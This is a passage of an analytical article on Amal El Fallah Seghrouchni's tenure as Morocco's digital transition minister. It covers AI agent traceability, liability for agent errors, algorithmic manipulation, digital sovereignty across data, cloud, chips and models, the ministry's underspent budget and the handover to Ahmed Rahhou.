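A parallel session that day discussed how to make agents traceable. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's co-chair called for verifiable identities for agents, traceable delegation, machine-readable permissions, auditable actions, and a way to revoke an agent's authority. She pointed to an Estonian initiative that is developing identity and registry frameworks for agents, along with a public-sector pilot.

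In the widow's case, each agent would sign its entries in a log. The log would show that the first agent received a document with the figure 3,000 and passed on 30,000, so an auditor could find the error in minutes. It would also show who had authorised the agent to read the file and which company supplied it. This largely solves the problem of a single hidden mistake, provided that every agent in the chain, including those of outside companies, keeps such a log.

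A log is less useful when each agent has done what it was told. The auditor would see a suspension, a deadline and a closure, all in order, and would have to judge whether someone should have foreseen the clash. The log also does not show why the first agent misread the figure or whether that agent will do so again.

Getting access to records is a further obstacle for victims, because the companies and ministries that keep them are often the ones that would have to pay. On El Fallah Seghrouchni's panel, Jhalak Kakkar of the National Law University in Delhi asked how people could prove harm without access to the models and to information about how they were affected. She suggested that companies might have to show that they had caused no harm. El Fallah Seghrouchni's documentation duty would help victims most if it came with a right to see the documents, which she did not spell out.

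### Manipulation and black boxes

Earlier in the same panel, El Fallah Seghrouchni distinguished effects outside human beings, such as climate change, from effects inside them. Most regulation deals with effects outside us. She said that an algorithm that manipulates a child's psychology has effects people can't measure or even perceive, and she asked how we could "audit our neurons". Two years earlier, in her industries.ma interview, she had named manipulation as a particular concern.

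She cited Chile as a model, crediting it with introducing the idea of cognitive rights in the early 2020s. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. The amendment is better suited to devices that read brain signals than to apps that keep children watching.

Her claim that such effects cannot be measured is too strong, because researchers can show different versions of an app to randomly chosen groups and compare how they behave. This can show an average effect, but it cannot prove that the app changed a particular child, which is what a claim for damages usually requires. The EU directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a child with a diagnosed illness might have a claim, but a child whose opinions or habits an app had subtly changed would not.

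She told the panel that regulators must be able to open the "black boxes of AI". Johnson reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that she said very few lawyers or sociologists can understand exactly what goes on inside them, and that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools. She put the size of current language models at 175 to 180 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was that size, and some later models are several times larger.

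The number matters less than she implied. Courts can't inspect a careless driver's neurons, so they judge the driving. They can likewise ask whether a ministry tested its agents, watched for errors and responded to complaints. Seeing how the agents work internally would be most useful to engineers who want to know whether a fault will recur.

### Transparency, oversight and severe risks

El Fallah Seghrouchni had already taken up the subject of black boxes in December 2024, two months after she became a minister, on a panel about transparency and explainability at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3* lists her under her AI Movement title, alongside Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency.

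People often use the two words for different things. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys told the Geneva session on trustworthy AI that transparency means an explainable model in one international standard, but system logs and other evidence in the EU's AI Act. The widow might be satisfied with a log showing where the wrong income came from, but an engineer who had to stop the error from recurring would want an explanation of the model. El Fallah Seghrouchni asked for both in Geneva, but her three obligations would provide only the log.

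Two other occasions concerned trust in digital public services. In December 2025 she gave an interview to TelQuel Impact (2025), which headlined it with her statement that Morocco should become a hub of digital trust. The supplement is produced with commercial partners and without TelQuel's newsroom. In May 2026 she took part in a study day on responsible AI in public administration, organised by the National School of Administration and the National Institute of Administration. MCG24's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the study day's subjects as the challenges of AI, the modernisation of the administration and international cooperation.

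In Geneva she did not mention jobs, disinformation or human extinction. In the same session, Türk spoke of growing concern about AI's effect on jobs, and Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, described its use to spread disinformation. El Fallah Seghrouchni came closest to discussing loss of control of AI when she said that algorithms must never be autonomous with regard to rights and the law. That limits what officials may hand over to a machine, but it assumes they could take the decision back. She did not discuss what would happen if a more capable system resisted.

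## What did she mean by AI sovereignty, and what did her ministry do about it?

Officials can take a decision back from an AI system only if they can do without that system or its supplier. This is one reason governments want digital sovereignty, which is control over the data, infrastructure and technology they depend on. El Fallah Seghrouchni returned to the subject throughout her two years as minister.

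At a World Bank summit in Washington in March 2025, she argued for a balance between sovereignty and interoperability, the ability of systems and rules from different countries to work together. *Morocco Advocates for a Balanced Approach to AI Development*, from the Embassy of Morocco in the United States, reports that she favoured a hybrid approach, "where states retain control over their critical infrastructures and sensitive data" but take part in an open and secure AI ecosystem. For example, a hospital might keep its patients' records on servers in Morocco and analyse them with a French company's model.

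She went further in later speeches. When she opened Morocco's first national AI conference in July 2025, she presented AI as a matter of both symbolic and material sovereignty, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco’s Deputy Minister Stresses AI Integration as Key to National Sovereignty*. Later that year, she spoke at the launch of an AI product by Orange Morocco, part of the French telecoms group Orange. APA News quoted her as saying there that digital transformation "cannot be achieved without national control over technology and data management".

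In New Delhi in February 2026, she warned of technological dependency and presented Morocco as "an actor, producer, and partner" in AI, as reported in Le7tv's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Highlights in New Delhi Morocco's Vision*. At UN Open Source Week in New York that June, she argued that countries must be able to understand technology, develop it and decide how to use it, not just have access to it. Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Morocco Outlines Digital Sovereignty Vision at UN Open Source Week* that she called Morocco's balance between global partners and national control a "third digital way".

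No country can achieve national control over technology in the literal sense. Even American AI companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines. The New York version is more realistic because a country can understand and adapt technology it does not own.

### What control takes at each layer

An AI service needs data, a cloud to store and process it, chips, a model, and people who can run all of these.

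Data is the easiest layer for Morocco to control, because Moroccan law binds the offices that hold the records. By November 2026, the ministry had collected about 300 million units of text and 10,000 hours of transcribed speech in Darija, or Moroccan Arabic, according to a parliamentary committee report cited by Hespress. If those units are tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the collection is small. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 50,000 times as many. Developers could use Morocco's collection to adapt and test a model, but could not build a large one from it alone.

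Control of the cloud depends on who runs it as well as where it is. The American company Oracle is setting up two cloud regions, or groups of data centres, in Morocco. Moroccan courts can reach data stored there, but American courts can too, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. A ministry can encrypt its files and keep the keys, but most cloud services have to decrypt data to work on it. One of El Fallah Seghrouchni's strategic priorities was a Moroccan sovereign cloud, which would keep critical data under national jurisdiction.

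Chips are the layer that Morocco cannot control. It has to buy advanced AI chips from foreign companies, mostly Nvidia, and the US government can restrict their export. Morocco can own the buildings, the power supply and the chips it has already bought. In Washington, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that Morocco had set up Africa's largest data centre in 2020, with a capacity of 3.1 petaflops. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, so the figure measures computing speed, not the size of a data centre. By the standard used in supercomputer rankings, about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would in theory reach that speed.

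Morocco can be more independent with models. Some developers, including the French company Mistral AI, publish models that anyone can download and run. A ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or stops serving Morocco. It can also train the model further on Darija or Tamazight. But it still depends on the developer for newer versions, and without them its model soon falls behind.

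Morocco cannot make the specialists it trains stay, and its target for training more of them is hard to reconcile with its enrollment. In New Delhi, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that 22,649 students were enrolled in strategic digital fields, and that Morocco aimed to raise the number of graduates from 8,000 a year to 22,500 by 2027. If a degree takes three years, 22,649 students produce about 7,500 graduates a year, close to the existing number. To reach the target on time, Morocco would have needed about three times as many students already, or many short courses. One such course, Job in Tech, aims to train 14,000 people over three years and had 2,664 in training.

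### What she inherited and what she began

Two of the main foundations of Morocco's digital policy were in place before El Fallah Seghrouchni took office. The government unveiled the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy in September 2024, according to African Business' *Morocco prepares for future with five-year digital plan*. The decree on how organisations of vital importance may use cloud providers dates from 22 October 2024, the day before the king appointed her. The computer she cited in Washington was also several years old.

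*Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI* (Kassouwi, 2025) reports that in May 2025 she told parliament about her own plans for an AI directorate, a digital hub with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), a national AI conference and a Jazari institute in each of Morocco's 12 regions. The institutes are centres of excellence for AI and digital technology.

The conference led to a national roadmap, which she presented in New Delhi as "AI Made in Morocco". *IA : le Maroc veut être aussi du côté des concepteurs* (Senhaji, 2026) explains the slogan as a wish to design technology and not only use it. Maroc.ma's *الرباط.. تقديم أبرز مستجدات خارطة الطريق "المغرب للذكاء الاصطناعي 2030* (2026) calls the roadmap "Morocco AI 2030". It has nearly the same three pillars under both names: sovereignty and trust, innovation and competitiveness, and impact and adoption.

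The ministry also signed agreements with foreign organisations, including a UNDP project (UNDP, 2025) and a memorandum with the French IT company Capgemini (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le ministère de la Transition numérique s’allie à Capgemini pour l’IA*, 2026). In the table, a dash means that the sources give no date or sum.

| Measure | Date | Money | Position in autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
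| National AI conference | 1–2 July 2025 | – | Complete; led to the roadmap | Kassouwi, APA News |
| Jazari institutes | Plan of May 2025 | – | Four of the planned 12 starting up | Kassouwi, Hespress |
| UNDP hub | September 2025 | US$38 million over three years | Agreement and launch | UNDP |
| Morocco AI 2030 / AI Made in Morocco | Public by February 2026 | Target of 100 billion dirhams in GDP by 2030 | First datasets and tools; national language model still to come | Le7tv, Maroc.ma, Hespress |
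| Sovereign cloud | A priority by late 2025 | – | Circular on a "cloud first" policy still to come | APA News, Hespress |
| Oracle cloud regions | – | About 1.4 billion dirhams | First region, in Casablanca, to start in 2026 | Hespress |
| Dakhla data centre campus | Announced by late 2025 | – | Still a project; planned size 500 megawatts | APA News, Hespress |
| Core Nexus Systems computing platform | – | – | Partnership; target of 36 megawatts | Hespress |
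| Capgemini memorandum | 16 July 2026 | – | Agreement on skills, start-ups and uses of AI | La Nouvelle Tribune |

The largest sum in the table, 100 billion dirhams, is a target for how much AI should add to Morocco's GDP, not a budget. It equals about 6% of the country's 2024 GDP. Even in 2030 it will be hard to tell whether Morocco has met the target, because economists would have to estimate how large GDP would have been without AI.

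The UNDP hub, which is meant to help Arab and African countries with AI and digital services, has a budget of US$38 million. Morocco promised US$8 million and UNDP promised US$1 million in kind. UNDP did not specify who would provide the other US$29 million, about three quarters of the total.

The roadmap's results came late in her term. In September, *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d'IA* (Mokhliss, 2026) reported that the roadmap was starting to produce deliverables. Besides the text and speech collections, the ministry had organised about 2,800 administrative procedures and analysed some 10,000 legal texts for Idarati, an assistant that answers questions about public services. It had also worked with Mistral on Voxtral, an open-source speech recognition model. Rahhou presented this work to parliament only three weeks after he took over, so most of it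 must date from her term.

Another project involved birth certificates. El Fallah Seghrouchni told African Business in 2025 that Morocco had 30 million on paper, most of them badly written, and that machine learning processed them with about 88% accuracy. If that means 88% of certificates are processed correctly, staff would have to find and correct the other 3.6 million.

Her plans for data centres were much further from completion. In the same interview, she said she wanted at least three, in the north, in Benguerir and in Dakhla, a city in disputed Western Sahara. She mentioned an investment firm's proposal for a US$16.6 billion centre near Tangier, which might involve Nvidia, and "very advanced talks" with the European Commission about an AI factory. She hoped Morocco could provide 2% or 3% of the world's data centre capacity, though all of Africa had less than 1%. A November 2026 Hespress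 account of the ministry's infrastructure projects included Dakhla but not the Tangier proposal or the European AI factory.

Her ministry also proposed Digital X.0, a framework law on digital matters that would set general principles and leave the details to later laws and decrees. When she left office, Morocco still had no law specifically on AI. In November 2026 Rahhou told Hespress that such a law was still under discussion, and it is unclear whether it will replace Digital X.0 or build on it.

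### Can a country be sovereign with foreign suppliers?

The main objection to her policy is that it relied on the same foreign companies it was meant to make Morocco less dependent on. Mistral helped with the models, Oracle was building cloud regions, and Capgemini was to train civil servants. Any large data centre would need foreign chips. A ministry that depends on all these suppliers has little bargaining power.

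Her hybrid approach is a partial answer. A country of Morocco's size cannot develop every layer itself, and refusing foreign technology would leave it with worse public services and fewer people who understand AI. So the state should keep what it cannot risk losing and buy the rest.

To apply this idea, the ministry planned a tool that hides sensitive data in a text before an advanced AI model receives it and puts the data back afterwards. Suppose a civil servant wants help with a letter to a widow about her pension. The tool replaces the widow's name and identity number with placeholders, a foreign model drafts the letter, and the tool restores the details on a computer in Morocco. The model's provider never sees her name, but if the letter mentions that her husband was the only doctor in a particular village, someone could still work out who she is.

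Whether the hybrid approach protects sovereignty depends mostly on how quickly the state could replace a supplier. If Mistral ended the partnership, the ministry could keep running the models it had downloaded. If Oracle suspended its service, a pension office with a tested backup elsewhere might be working again within days, while one that had built its software around Oracle's own tools might need a year. If the United States stopped chip exports, Morocco's existing computers would still work, but it could not easily add more. In her speeches, El Fallah Seghrouchni named what to keep under national control but gave no such test for what to buy. A rule that every critical service must have a tested replacement would have made the hybrid approach much more convincing.

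Sovereignty in her sense also belongs to the state, and citizens may want protection from the state. Keeping data on a Moroccan server protects it better from foreign courts, but not from Moroccan officials who misuse it. She recognised part of this problem when she called for an ethical and transparent framework for AI, developed with Morocco's data protection commission.

### Criticism of the results

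Kassouwi pointed out in May 2025 that many of Morocco's AI initiatives were still at the project stage and that their success would depend on implementation. El Fallah Seghrouchni had been in office for seven months, so the remark served mainly as a warning. Seventeen months later, it still applied to the data centres, most of the Jazari institutes and the AI law.

Rahhou was also critical, though he did not blame her by name. Hespress reported that on 10 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that public contracts in AI should not be confined to the state and the public sector, and that too small a share was currently open to others. This matters for sovereignty because Moroccan start-ups can hardly become alternatives to foreign suppliers if they cannot win contracts from their own government.

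The most serious evidence against the ministry comes from its own accounts. By mid-October 2026, days before she left, it had committed only 6.31% of the roughly 1.73 billion dirhams available for the year. This means it had formally set aside 108.9 million for particular expenses, such as contracts. It had paid out 88% of that, about 96 million.

The ministry explained that the budget directorate had not yet approved a transfer of 1.52 billion dirhams. If that sum is part of the 1.73 billion, it accounts for most of the uncommitted money. But that would leave about 210 million dirhams, and the ministry had committed only around half of it after more than nine months. Her other results were also modest. For example, she had said that 22% of administrative procedures were fully digital.

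El Fallah Seghrouchni cited international rankings in her defence. In New Delhi she said that Morocco had risen 14 places in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, to 87th, and credited the work on responsible AI, data governance and the sovereign cloud. The index measures how prepared a government is to use AI, so a higher ranking does not show that services have improved. A year earlier, in Washington, she had cited a rise of 11 places in a 2024 digitalisation index, but she had been minister for only about ten weeks of that year.

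### The handover to Ahmed Rahhou

The Authenticity and Modernity Party came first in the election of 23 September 2026, and its coordinator, Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, became head of government. Her 32-member cabinet was the first in Morocco to include AI in its structure, according to Le360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*. El Fallah Seghrouchni had been a minister delegate under the head of government, while Rahhou became a full minister for artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform. Aïcha Guellaa became his minister delegate for administrative reform.

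Rahhou is an engineer who began his career in the IT department of the airline Royal Air Maroc. He later ran the bank CIH, represented Morocco at the European Union and chaired the national competition authority. Critics objected that he was 68 and not an AI specialist. In Le360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l'IA*, Wadie El Mouden replied that a minister needs to choose good experts and produce results, not design algorithms. El Fallah Seghrouchni's term gives this view some support, because her ministry did not spend its budget even though she knew far more about AI than most ministers.

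At the handover on 19 October, Hespress reported, she listed her achievements as Digital Morocco 2030, the national AI conference, the AI roadmap and a national plan for administrative reform. The conference and the roadmap were her own initiatives. The government had launched Digital Morocco 2030 before she arrived, so listing it somewhat overstates her role, but she could fairly claim to have given AI a larger place in it.

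Rahhou has kept most of her programme. In November he promised to speed up AI Made in Morocco alongside Digital Morocco 2030, according to اليوم 24's *الحكومة تكشف عن خطة بـ2.5 مليار درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمغرب* (2026). He also plans to raise 2.5 billion dirhams for start-ups. He is starting up the four Jazari institutes, which cover core AI work, educational technology, industry and smart cities. The national language model, the Oracle and Dakhla projects and the "cloud first" policy remain on the ministry's agenda for 2027.

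Rahhou's plan for an AI law may do less for sovereignty than El Fallah Seghrouchni's speeches suggested. He told Hespress that it would regulate how people use AI and place no obligations on the global companies that provide it. The law would ban some uses, require permission or monitoring for others, and leave the rest unrestricted. For example, nobody could exploit a person's voice or image without consent. Rahhou said the European Union had taken the same approach, but the EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. A Moroccan office could face penalties for misusing a foreign model, while its supplier would have no specific duties under the AI law.

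The new ministry also has an internal dispute to settle. Unnamed insiders describe a growing disagreement between Rahhou and Guellaa over who is responsible for what, according to a report in the newspaper Assabah relayed by Le360's *Rahhou vs Guellaa*.
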